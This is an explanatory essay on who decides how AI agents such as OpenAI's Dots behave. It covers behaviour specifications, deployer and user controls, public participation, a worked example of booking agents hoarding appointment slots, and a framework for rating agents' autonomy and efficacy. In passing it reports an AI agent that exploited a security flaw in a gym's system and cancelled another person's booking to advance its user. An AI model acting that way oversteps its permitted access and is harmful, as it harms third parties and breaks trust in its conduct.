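# Public Participation in Deciding How AI Agents Should Behave

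## What is an AI agent, and who decides how it behaves?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals by taking actions, often many in a row, with limited direction from a person. Agents order groceries, send email and spend money, and their actions affect people who never chose to use one, such as a shopkeeper who receives an automated refund claim. Public participation in deciding how agents behave means involving people from outside both government and the companies that build agents. It ranges from learning about a decision to having the final say in it. The question of who decides matters most when a *societal goal* is at stake, meaning an aim that a community holds as a whole and that users' individual choices may fail to achieve, such as fair access to a scarce service.

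### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text in reply to a person, and anything that happens next happens because the person acts on that text. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) contrast ChatGPT-3.5, an early chat model from OpenAI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model running with tools such as control of a web browser. ChatGPT-3.5 could influence what its readers thought and decided, but it could not take actions online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools could carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision and change things itself by sending commands to other software. Stronger reasoning accounts for part of the difference, and the tools account for much of the rest.

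The line between agents and other systems is not sharp. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. They define agents more narrowly, as systems that can take increasingly complex and consequential action towards goals, across several domains, with limited outside control. A system can meet each part of this definition to a greater or lesser degree.

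OpenAI's Dots are a consumer example from late 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company launched them in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a dot that monitors an internet bill, flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives further examples. A dot may notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. A chatbot could draft that request, but a dot can also send it. A dot may also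 watch several websites for apartments or help to rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event.

In each of these cases the user is the agent's *principal*, the person it acts for and takes instructions from. The shop, the volunteers and everyone else who wants the same apartment are *affected people*, meaning people the agent's actions have consequences for, whether or not they have an agent of their own.

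### The layers at which behaviour is set

Nobody decides alone how a dot behaves. Its conduct is the product of five layers of control, and different people hold each of them.

The first stage is **training**, in which the *developer*, the organisation that trains the model or builds the agent, adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Developers commonly do part of this by paying people to compare answers and then training the model towards the preferred ones. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions* that this method leaves the values it instils unstated and inherits the biases of whoever supplied the comparisons. The raters therefore have some influence, but the developer chooses the raters, the questions and how to use the comparisons, without involving users or affected people in those choices.

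A **behaviour specification** is a developer's written account of how its models should act, which it uses in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. This version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as including attention to the circumstances of the people whom the model's actions affect. Including this concern for affected people does not give them a part in writing the document.

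A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions by assigning each rule and instruction a level of authority. The model should give priority to the higher level. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor companies building on the model can override, from a larger set of defaults. A hard rule prohibits the model from helping someone make a bomb, but a user can generally get the model to mock him because the policy against abuse is only a default.

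OpenAI writes all of this itself. According to Beltoft and colleagues, the primary author of Anthropic's current constitution is the philosopher Amanda Askell, who drew on the views of AI researchers who had worked with Claude. They object that the document has moved from outside sources, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, towards Anthropic's own reasoning, and they call the result illegitimate because it weakens the connection between Claude's values and those of its users. That is a harsh verdict on a text that gives reasons for every rule, and it depends on their premise that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them. The narrower point, that the people who wrote the document work for or with the company that sells the model, holds without that premise.

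Models also don't always follow the rules written for them. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the October revision, quotes the company's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Ambiguity in the text widens the gap between rules and behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, which leaves training to fill in the rest. Members of the public who won a change to the wording would therefore still need to check whether the model's behaviour had changed.

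The third layer belongs to the **deployer**, the organisation that puts an agent to use and sets its tools, permissions and instructions. For Dots, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. A bank that builds a customer service agent on OpenAI's model is only partly a deployer, since it also builds the agent, and OpenAI's documents call such a firm a "developer". The role matters because of the power that comes with it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both could run on the same model, and whoever grants the permission to trade makes the larger decision about risk.

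OpenAI has used this layer to restrict what a dot can do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that never gives the agent access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. According to the same page, websites can block agents or let them in, so a shop can turn a dot away. A rival customer who wants the last item in stock has no similar control, and a volunteer whose shift a dot proposes to move can only complain to the organiser.

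The **user's request** comes next. The user chooses which accounts to connect, sets the dot's goals, defines what it may do on its own, and can add custom rules. In the United States, users approve purchases through the wallet. The specification gives these choices a good deal of weight. An earlier version, OpenAI (2025), directs the model to obey user and developer instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Within those limits the user decides, and nobody else has a say, including the people competing with that user for an apartment.

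**Law** is the last layer, though it constrains all the others. Legislatures write it, regulators and courts apply it, and it can bind the developer, the deployer and the user. Beltoft and colleagues, whose running example is a publicly backed Danish model, treat law as a minimum, so a model's constitution may be stricter than the law but never looser. Law is the only one of the five layers in which people who neither build nor use agents have an established role, through elections. Their influence is uneven, because a developer may offer one model in many countries while a citizen votes in one, and a small country's voters clearly have less influence over a foreign developer than over a domestic one. Beltoft and colleagues go further and say that models designed for deployment everywhere are in practice fully accountable nowhere. This is too strong, since a state can regulate what companies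 offer to its residents.

### Proposed roles for developers, governments and the public

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), an early book-length study written mostly by researchers at Google, treats alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the right values, as a relation between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these over another, for example by serving its user at everyone else's expense or its developer at the user's expense. The study proposes judging what is disproportionate by principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation, including its laws and norms.

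If society is a party to the relation, somebody has to speak for it, and the study gave each group something to do.

- *Developers* should anticipate and reduce risks, seek input from a broad range of people, and communicate openly about what their assistants can do and how they may fail. They should develop shared industry practices, work with governments on regulation, and let outsiders audit and attack-test their models.
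- *Governments* can fund research on safe and ethical development, promote digital literacy so that citizens are able to contribute, set up committees to assess the effects of assistants, and establish public agencies to evaluate the most advanced systems.
- *Members of the public* can press for governance initiatives that take wide input, and take part in them. They can raise neglected issues, such as algorithmic bias and unemployment caused by technology, and hold companies and politicians to account over them. They can also favour responsible developers when they buy, and educate themselves and others about AI.

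Researchers had a list too, which included the question of how assistants acting for different users can avoid getting in one another's way.

The division is lopsided because developers and governments already have the powers they need to follow the study's recommendations, such as opening a model to auditors or founding an agency. The public's tasks are to advocate, take part, choose between products and learn, all of which work by persuading somebody else to decide differently. Consumer choice is the most direct of the four, but it is open only to customers, so it does little for people affected by other people's agents. The study recommends that developers and policymakers treat alignment as a public matter and prioritize legitimacy, but it does not settle how much weight the public's input should carry.

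A year later, Gabriel returned to the same three groups in his paper with Kasirzadeh, which proposes rating every agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They claim in the abstract that this framework gives developers, policymakers and members of the public the opportunity to govern agents in ways that better fit collective societal goals. The reasoning is sensible. Without a common scale, a regulator may apply identical standards to a system that follows a fixed script and to one that acts independently, which burdens the harmless system or leaves the risky one with too little oversight. A rating would show which agents warrant continuous monitoring.

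Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assert this benefit but do not test it. They rate four systems themselves, including ChatGPT-3.5 and a Waymo self-driving car, and discuss what each dimension implies for oversight. They report no trial in which a developer, an official or a group of citizens used the ratings and made a better decision as a result. They call the framework preliminary and say that selecting and validating metrics is a significant task that remains to be done. The claim has even less support for the public, whom they leave out when they list industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies as the people who should help refine the efficacy scale.

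### Arnstein's ladder of participation

A shared description would at most help people take part. How much power they have is a separate matter, and the standard way of describing it comes from Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", published in 1969 in a journal for American planners. It ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens hold over the decision. The rungs fall into three bands, which Beltoft and colleagues have applied to the writing of AI constitutions.

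In the lowest band, nonparticipation, those in power stage participation to lend legitimacy to what they have already decided. In the middle band, tokenism, they inform or consult citizens but have no obligation to act on what they hear. The top band, citizen power, ranges from partnership, in which citizens share the decision with the authorities, through delegated power, in which they hold authority over part of it, to full citizen control.

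One person can be on different rungs at different layers. The owner of a dot has close to full control over which accounts it may access, but can only comment on the Model Spec that governs it.

An example of nonparticipation would be a company that decides what its shopping agent may do, then holds a public forum on the question and cites the attendance as approval. Beltoft and colleagues call this kind of abuse "participation washing". They warn that it could happen under their own proposal, since a committee could collect citizens' arguments and ignore them all, and they concede that it is hard to prevent through design.

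The Model Spec is an example of informing and consulting. OpenAI informs people by publishing the text and consults them by asking for feedback, but it keeps the decision. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI researcher Jason Wolfe discussed where people can read the text and give feedback, and how the company revises it partly in response. Beltoft and colleagues do not mean the harsh label "tokenism" as a dismissal, and they place most of the citizen input in their own scheme in the same band. Such input can reveal where a model's stated values clash with what people experience in using it. It cannot resolve a conflict of values or produce the final wording, which they want a body with real authority to do.

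That body is their example of shared power. It is a joint committee of developers and citizens that decides which provisions enter a model's constitution, and so what any agent built on the model should do. So far they have only simulated it. The simulated committee had 50 seats, half for developers and half for citizens drawn by lot from a population of 1,000, and a provision passed if at least half the members voted for it. When three quarters or more of the citizens acted in bad faith, the median share of adopted provisions that were harmless was 0.58. It rose to 1.00 when developers held three quarters of the seats, though Beltoft and colleagues note that this reduced citizens' genuine power. The simulation also assumed that no developer acts in bad faith, so extra developer seats were bound to look safe. Anyone who wants the public on the committee as a check on developers has reason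 to reject that assumption.

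## When does serving the user conflict with a goal of society?

An agent that serves its user well often serves society too, so a committee of developers and citizens would mainly need to decide what agents should do when the two conflict. An agent that finds its user a cheaper internet contract harms nobody, except perhaps the old provider. Conflict arises when many people want something scarce and an agent can get more of it for its own user by leaving less for the rest. Political scientists call this a *collective action problem*, in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each member can gain by defecting while the others cooperate. Gabriel and colleagues expect loyal assistants to make such problems worse, because they give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interest without the social norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain them. For example,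 a woman who phones a clinic to reserve three appointments has to explain herself to a receptionist, but her agent can reserve them through a web form without explaining anything to anyone.

### A worked example: holding medical appointments

Agents have already begun to book medical appointments, though the example that follows and its numbers are invented. In *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, Hughes (2026) reports that the booking company's chief executive called the invitation a "contrarian move" in an industry still wary of agents. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of the American hospital system Emory Healthcare, expects patients' agents to arrive whether or not hospitals want them. Safdar thinks health systems must either block these agents or build their own.

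Suppose everyone in a town uses an agent to book appointments with the same group of specialists. An agent can book one slot, or it can hold several while its user chooses one and then release the others. If no agent holds extra slots, everyone waits 10 days. If only one agent does, its user waits 4 days. If all agents do, everyone waits 14 days. If all but one do, the user of that one agent waits 16 days. The table gives one user's wait in each case.

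| | No other agent holds extra slots | Every other agent holds extra slots |
|---|---|---|
| **Her agent books one slot** | 10 days | 16 days |
| **Her agent holds several slots** | 4 days | 14 days |

Holding slots saves her six days if nobody else does it and two days if everybody else does. An agent that aims only to shorten her wait should therefore hold slots whatever the other agents do. The same is true of every other agent, so the town waits 14 days instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. No agent has malfunctioned, disobeyed its user or broken a rule, unlike the agent in News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026), which found a security flaw and cancelled another person's booking.

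The average wait rises by four days because agents release some slots too late for anyone else to take them, leaving the specialist idle. If holding slots only reordered the queue, the average would stay at 10 days, since any time one patient saved would be added to other patients' waits.

Experiments with real models have produced similar waste. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct evidence about the services open to them and chose independently. Their choices were too concentrated, which left capacity unused, and showing them how many agents they were competing with did not solve the problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they had. When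 the resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting the agents learn from experience both made overload worse, although overload was reduced when the agents formed groups. These are mostly coordination failures, which agents might avoid if they could better predict one another's choices. The appointment problem is harder, because an agent that predicted everything correctly would still hold the slots.

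Some losses among agents have causes other than a clash of interests. *Worse Together* (2026) compares separate agents for several users with a single coordinator in four environments. The separate agents often did worse, partly because they left work unfinished or because requests never reached them. An agent can also serve its user without harming others. In the negotiation games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who let an AI delegate bargain for them gained 0.201 on average, while their unassisted counterparts gained slightly more, 0.218. Good bargaining can leave both sides better off. But a specialist's week has a fixed number of hours, so an agent that takes three of them for its user can't make up the loss to anyone else.

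A developer that tested its booking agent on one user at a time would miss all this and record an excellent result of 4 days. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone.

### Objective, limit or information

Suppose the town's goal is prompt care for everyone. Developers and deployers can have an agent pursue that goal, use the goal to limit what the agent does for its user, or have the agent tell her about it.

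If the goal is an *objective*, the agent tries to shorten the town's waits as well as its user's, and trades one against the other. The result depends heavily on how much weight it gives its user's time. If holding a second slot saves the user 48 hours but makes fifty strangers each wait an hour longer, an agent that counts everyone's time equally gives up the slot, while one that gives its user's time just 5% more weight keeps it, because her 48 hours now count as 50.4. There is no agreed figure for that weight. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that an assistant should be strictly impartial, since the idea of an assistant seems to allow some partiality towards its user. To put urgent cases first, the agent would also need to know how ill the fifty strangers are, which is private. It might also give away a slot that its user badly needs.

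A *limit* rules out certain actions but otherwise lets the agent stay loyal to its user. For example, a rule might bar agents from holding more than one appointment slot per patient. An agent can follow this rule without knowing anything about other patients' illnesses, and the clinic can check compliance in its own booking records. Gabriel and colleagues describe the usual way of aligning assistants similarly, with the user's goals determining what the system tries to achieve and society's values constraining how it does so.

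If one small developer adopts a limit and its rivals don't, its customers wait longer than everyone else and have a reason to switch. Developers then face the same dilemma as their users, and Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competition may push deployed systems towards aggressive behaviour. Gabriel and colleagues propose that a regulator impose such constraints, or that practitioners agree on them, with penalties large enough that no provider gains by breaking them. The clinic could enforce a limit alone for its own appointments by refusing a second booking for the same patient.

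The clinic could also charge for holding slots, and the size of the charge needed can be worked out from the table. If a user dislikes the charge as much as *d* extra days of waiting, holding alone is like waiting 4 + *d* days instead of 10, and holding when everyone else does is like waiting 14 + *d* days instead of 16. A charge worth less than two days changes nothing. Between two and six days, holding is still better for her when nobody else does it but not when everybody does, so some agents would probably carry on. Above six days, no agent has a reason to hold. But a poor patient will feel a given fee more than a rich one, so the clinic would shorten the queue while letting rich patients pay to keep holding slots, whereas a flat limit would treat rich and poor alike.

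However, limits can also block reasonable actions. A patient who doesn't yet know which of two hospitals will treat her has a good reason to hold a slot at each. Gabriel and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write a complete list of constraints in advance, because many social dilemmas don't fit neat rules. One of their examples is whether to buy a ticket for a neighbourhood fireworks show that is clearly visible from the street.

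The agent can instead pass the goal on as *information*. Before it holds three slots until Friday, it tells the user that this will probably delay other patients and that the clinic asks people to keep only one. She then decides, which works if she hadn't thought about the other patients. But the message doesn't change the numbers in the table, so a user who cares only about her own wait has as much reason to hold the slots as before. The experiment on unused capacity is only weak evidence here because it informed agents rather than people, who may feel ashamed of taking more than their share. Information works better when the user's interests coincide with those of other patients. An agent that finds a second clinic with free appointments tomorrow helps its user and shortens the queue she leaves. Gabriel and colleagues suggest something similar for traffic: users could volunteer information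 that lets networked assistants route vehicles around congestion.

A limit works best for the booking problem if it applies to everyone's agents. A message explaining the reason for the limit would make it easier to accept. The town might still have to vote on which version of the limit to adopt.

### Where societal goals come from

The example assumed that the town wants prompt care for everyone. Someone has to establish that, and four recent accounts differ on how.

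John P. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, looks to the *public values* a community already holds. The term comes from the policy scholar Barry Bozeman and refers to near-consensus beliefs about the rights and benefits citizens should have, what they owe society and one another, and the principles on which government should rest. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported freedom of speech and physical safety, and over 80% supported access to health care. Nelson thinks such values are a steadier guide than polls about particular technologies, because people change their views of a new technology as they learn about it, while the values behind those views change slowly. An official who wanted to shorten the queue could therefore appeal to a value that most residents already accept. But a patient who holds three slots also believes in access to health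 care, especially her own, and the survey doesn't settle what anyone should give up to improve access.

The United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals already provide a list of goals with international support. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) reads them as kinds of freedom. *Freedom as capability* concerns the conditions within a person that enable her to live a dignified life, and Fourie's starting points for it include the goals on health, education and food. *Freedom as opportunity* concerns the options her surroundings offer, such as decent work and reduced inequality. Officials, developers, independent experts and affected people would first define these freedoms for the AI system under review, then judge for each goal whether the system clearly enables the freedom, clearly constrains it or has mixed effects.

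Applying Fourie's framework to booking agents might lead to the judgement that they improve health for people who have one but increase inequality between those people and patients who still use the phone. The example left out the second effect because it assumed that everyone had an agent. Gabriel and colleagues raise a stronger version of this worry, in which a hospital accepts appointments only through an assistant and so shuts out anyone without a good one. Fourie's framework helps identify such effects, but it is meant to help policymakers choose a response, so it produces a record of arguments and a decision rather than an instruction that an agent could follow.

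While Nelson and Fourie begin from things that people agree on, Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, began from their disagreement. He argued that the task is to find fair principles for AI, which people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common targets for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties at once, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's conduct to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with whatever principles emerge from a fair process. In the town, somebody must be able to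 justify a 16-day wait to the patient who endures it, which takes more than explaining that other patients told their agents to hold slots.

Patients' claims also differ in strength. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Someone with a suspected tumour has a stronger claim to Tuesday's appointment than someone due for a routine check, but a limit of one slot each treats them the same. The talk's full title recommends adding randomness to such decisions, which here might mean a lottery that gives urgent patients more tickets. A lottery seems wrong for the suspected tumour, since hardly anyone would want the routine patient to have even a small chance of going first. It is more attractive among patients with similar needs, because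 it removes the advantage of having the fastest agent.

It is difficult to find a process that meets Gabriel and Keeling's standard. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three leading methods: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback and training on a written constitution. They conclude that where people reasonably disagree, none gives a model's answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

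In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose human flourishing as the goal, which includes physical and mental health, purpose, character and close relationships. They compare this to the change in psychology when researchers who had concentrated on mental illness began to study what makes a life go well. They point out that a system can satisfy every safety rule and still flatter or distract its users. A booking agent designed this way might remind its user that she has put off a check-up for a year, but it would be less help in deciding who gets the appointment. Laukkonen and colleagues want individuals and communities to define flourishing for themselves, but that doesn't settle which of two patients should get Tuesday's slot when both would be better off with it.

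Fair treatment of claims suits the booking problem best because it is the only one of these accounts designed mainly for conflicts between people. It gives little guidance on what those people should want, so a fair process would need public values or the UN goals as inputs. It also doesn't settle whether a public body or a company has the right to run that process.

### Objections to giving agents societal goals

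"Prompt care for everyone" is too vague to settle whether an agent may hold a second slot for an hour. Nelson concedes that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but that people disagree vehemently about what is fair in practice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains that when developers train models on abstract principles anyway, the annotators who compare a model's answers must decide which answer fits the principles better and which principle takes priority when two conflict. One annotator may put reducing a patient's anxiety first where a colleague would put it second. Judges have similar discretion, but the paper argues that annotators have too much of it and that nobody scrutinises how they use it.

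The comparison with judges also suggests the best reply. Law works with equally broad values, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) identifies the tools that make this possible, including standards, balancing tests and proportionality analysis. Applying a proportionality test to the one-slot limit would mean asking whether shorter waits are a legitimate aim, whether the limit achieves it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden on patients. The third question might well lead to a different rule. If every hold expired after two hours, a patient could check with her employer, and the slot would still be released early enough for someone else to use. The goal can stay vague because people use it to choose a precise rule, which the agent then follows. This works only if the people choosing the rule give their reasons in public,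 as courts do. *Legal Alignment* warns that without comparable transparency and public involvement, choices in AI alignment will remain closed to scrutiny.

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good. The limit on slots isn't paternalistic, because it overrides a patient's choice for the good of other patients. Promoting flourishing is more open to the charge, as Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge, because a system with hidden ideas about the good life could push its users towards them in the name of kindness. They answer by distinguishing "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". A user has consented to being talked out of cancelling check-ups if she asked her agent to do it, but not if the developer decided on its own that she needs it. The distinction is sound, but it requires a real choice. Consent means little when it consists of a default setting that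 few people notice, or when the only clinic in town accepts bookings from just one company's agent.

**State control.** A personal agent may have access to its user's messages, calendar and medical history. A government that could write societal goals into the agent might have it report on its user, or refuse to book her a train to a protest, in the name of public order. Gabriel and colleagues offer a partial answer. They count an assistant as misaligned if it favours society too much at the user's expense, for example by unduly restricting her freedom for the sake of national security. They also hold that assistants must respect rights, not weigh them against other interests. Laukkonen and colleagues would add many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution controls what every agent does.

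It also matters whether a societal goal is given to an agent as an objective or as a published limit. An agent with public order as an objective has a reason to act against its user whenever that would serve the goal. A published limit can only stop it from doing certain things for her, and she can read the limit and contest it. But a ban on booking trains to protests would also be a limit, so she also needs rights that a court will enforce. Where a government controls both the courts and the developers, none of these safeguards would work. But such a government could take control of people's agents whether or not anyone had already given them societal goals.

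## How can an agent's characteristics be described in common terms?

Anyone writing a rule about holding appointment slots has to say which agents it covers, but people may mean different things by "booking agent", from software that lists free appointments to an agent that books and pays. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a common description, the *agentic profile*, which rates an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. From these ratings, a regulator should be able to judge how much oversight the agent needs (autonomy), how much risk it poses (efficacy), how hard its behaviour is to verify (goal complexity) and how widely the rules must reach (generality).

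### The four dimensions

Autonomy, goal complexity and generality each have a simple list of levels.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | None: acts only as its principal dictates | None: pursues no goal, so is not an agent | Null: cannot perform a task in any domain |
| **1** | Restricted: automates one task, while the principal directly oversees the rest | Minimal: pursues one goal fairly directly | Single speciality: masters one task, such as one game |
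| **2** | Partial: automates a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over at any time | Low: pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Task domain: masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| **3** | Intermediate: does most tasks alone, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Intermediate: breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Multiple domains: works across fields that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
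| **4** | High: does every task alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees the others | High: balances and orders many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Majority of domains: works across most human cognitive tasks |
| **5** | Full: does every task without oversight or control | Unbounded: can also generate its own goals and interpret vague ones | Fully general: can do every human cognitive task |

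The autonomy scale adapts the levels of automation that regulators already use for self-driving cars. An A.1 agent is predictable enough that a periodic review may suffice, whereas an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy, the top level, undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned.

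They compare a complex goal to a maze, which is harder to get through if it is large and offers many choices at each junction. Turning off a light is easy, while choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is very hard. A goal also becomes more complex if the agent must balance several aims, or achieve one aim while preventing something else. A regulator can easily check whether an agent has met a simple goal, for example by comparing a summarising agent's output with summaries that people wrote. If the agent pursues a long plan with many trade-offs, people may be unable to judge the result directly, and may need layered systems of evaluation or tools that examine the model's internal workings.

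An agent's generality determines whether rules for one sector are enough. A specialised agent can do serious damage in its own field, but the damage is unlikely to spread. A general agent may carry risks from one sector into another, or behave unexpectedly in a setting nobody planned for. It may also replace a wider range of workers. An influential earlier scale by Morris and colleagues sorted systems into "narrow" and "general", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced this division with degrees of generality.

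Assessing an agent's efficacy requires two judgements, the first of which is about its causal impact on its environment. An agent that can only observe has no impact. An agent with *constrained* impact makes small changes that are usually local and temporary. *Intermediate* impact is substantial and lasting, and *comprehensive* impact approaches full control.

The second judgement concerns the environment itself. A *simulated* environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a *mediated* environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret, decide on or act on its output. In a *physical* environment, the agent handles tangible objects without a human intermediary, and its actions may be irreversible. The matrix combines the two judgements.

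| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| **Mediated** | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| **Physical** | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Except in the column for agents that only observe, the level in each cell is the environment's number (1 to 3) plus the number for the degree of impact (1 to 3), minus one. Intermediate impact (2) in a physical environment (3) is therefore rated E.4. An agent confined to a simulation may need only basic controls, while one that runs critical infrastructure needs an impact assessment and comprehensive safety measures.

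### The four published profiles

The profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published in 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced both language models they covered. The profiles still show how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their own scales.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
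| **Efficacy** | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| **Goal complexity** | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| **Generality** | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses its own moves, but people start and end its games and deal with technical faults, so it reaches only A.3. Waymo's car reaches A.4 because it drives by itself and may ask for human help only in unusual cases. Its goals are complex because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort, but driving is its only task. ChatGPT-3.5 can do a wider range of tasks, including translating, advising and writing code, but it cannot act.

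A single score for "how agentic" a system is would hide these differences. Waymo's car needs strict road safety rules, but bank or school regulators can ignore it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less direct power over the physical world but could be used in any of those sectors.

### Profiling the booking agent

The booking agent from the invented town can be rated in the same way. At first it searches the specialists' calendars, compares them with its user's diary and holds a few slots. It then asks her which appointment to confirm and waits for her to approve the payment. Later she lets it confirm and pay for any appointment under $200 without asking her.

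Before the change, the agent is at A.3, because it does most of the work alone but needs her for the critical decisions. Afterwards it is at A.4, because it does everything alone in certain circumstances and she oversees the remaining cases.

Its efficacy is harder to rate. A hold affects one clinic's calendar for a few days, so the impact is constrained at first. The appointment becomes firm only when the user acts, so the environment is roughly mediated and the rating is E.2. Even this rating fits the matrix only loosely, because the agent places the hold without anyone's involvement.

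Once the agent can pay, the matrix has no clear cell for it. The environment isn't simulated, because a real patient gets a real appointment. It isn't physical, because the agent handles no tangible objects. It isn't mediated, because that requires a human intermediary and this agent sends the payment straight to the clinic's software. If a rater called it mediated because a doctor still has to see the patient, every online purchase would be mediated too, since somebody has to pack the parcel. The category would then no longer separate agents that act from chatbots that advise.

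The degree of impact is also debatable, because a paid booking is lasting but concerns only one slot. A rater could assign E.2 or E.3 using the mediated row, or E.3 or E.4 using the physical row. The profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed that system mainly in a mediated environment, but noted that its tools let it affect the world more directly.

Permission to pay gives the agent more power but doesn't make it cleverer or more versatile, so its other two ratings don't change. It breaks the goal of seeing a specialist into fairly direct steps, such as finding clinics and checking dates, so it stays at GC.3. Its tasks all concern appointments, so it stays at G.2.

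| | Asks before confirming and paying | Confirms and pays by itself under $200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | A.3 | A.4 |
| **Efficacy** | E.2 | E.3, though E.2 and E.4 are defensible |
| **Goal complexity** | GC.3 | GC.3 |
| **Generality** | G.2 | G.2 |

The comparison is useful to a regulator because it shows that the user moved the agent into the group that may need continuous monitoring by changing one setting, without anyone retraining the model.

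But the town waited because every agent held extra slots, which neither profile shows. This agent could hold extra slots both before and after the change, and an agent that holds three slots has the same profile as an agent that holds one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise part of the problem. They say efficacy rises dramatically when a service with hundreds of millions of users adopts an agent, and they suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve the matrix. Still, the current matrix rates one agent in one environment and has no place to record how many other people are running the same agent.

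### Problems with the ratings

AlphaGo's rating of E.1 doesn't follow from the matrix. Impact is supposed to reflect how much control an agent has over outcomes in its environment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say AlphaGo has complete mastery of its small domain. Comprehensive control of a simulated environment would be E.3. They give it E.1 because it can affect only the result of a game and cannot alter the rules. The low rating is sensible, since E.3 would put a Go program level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet operating a web browser, but it seems to come from a prior judgement that Go is harmless. A company could likewise argue that a trading agent should get a low rating because it affects only prices and cannot alter the rules of the exchange.

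The levels are also ordinal, meaning they rank agents without showing how far apart they are, like finishing places in a race. Adding or averaging them therefore makes no sense. Simple addition would give Waymo's car 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13, but counting each level of generality three times would put Claude ahead by 19 to 18, and the framework gives no basis for choosing one weighting over the other.

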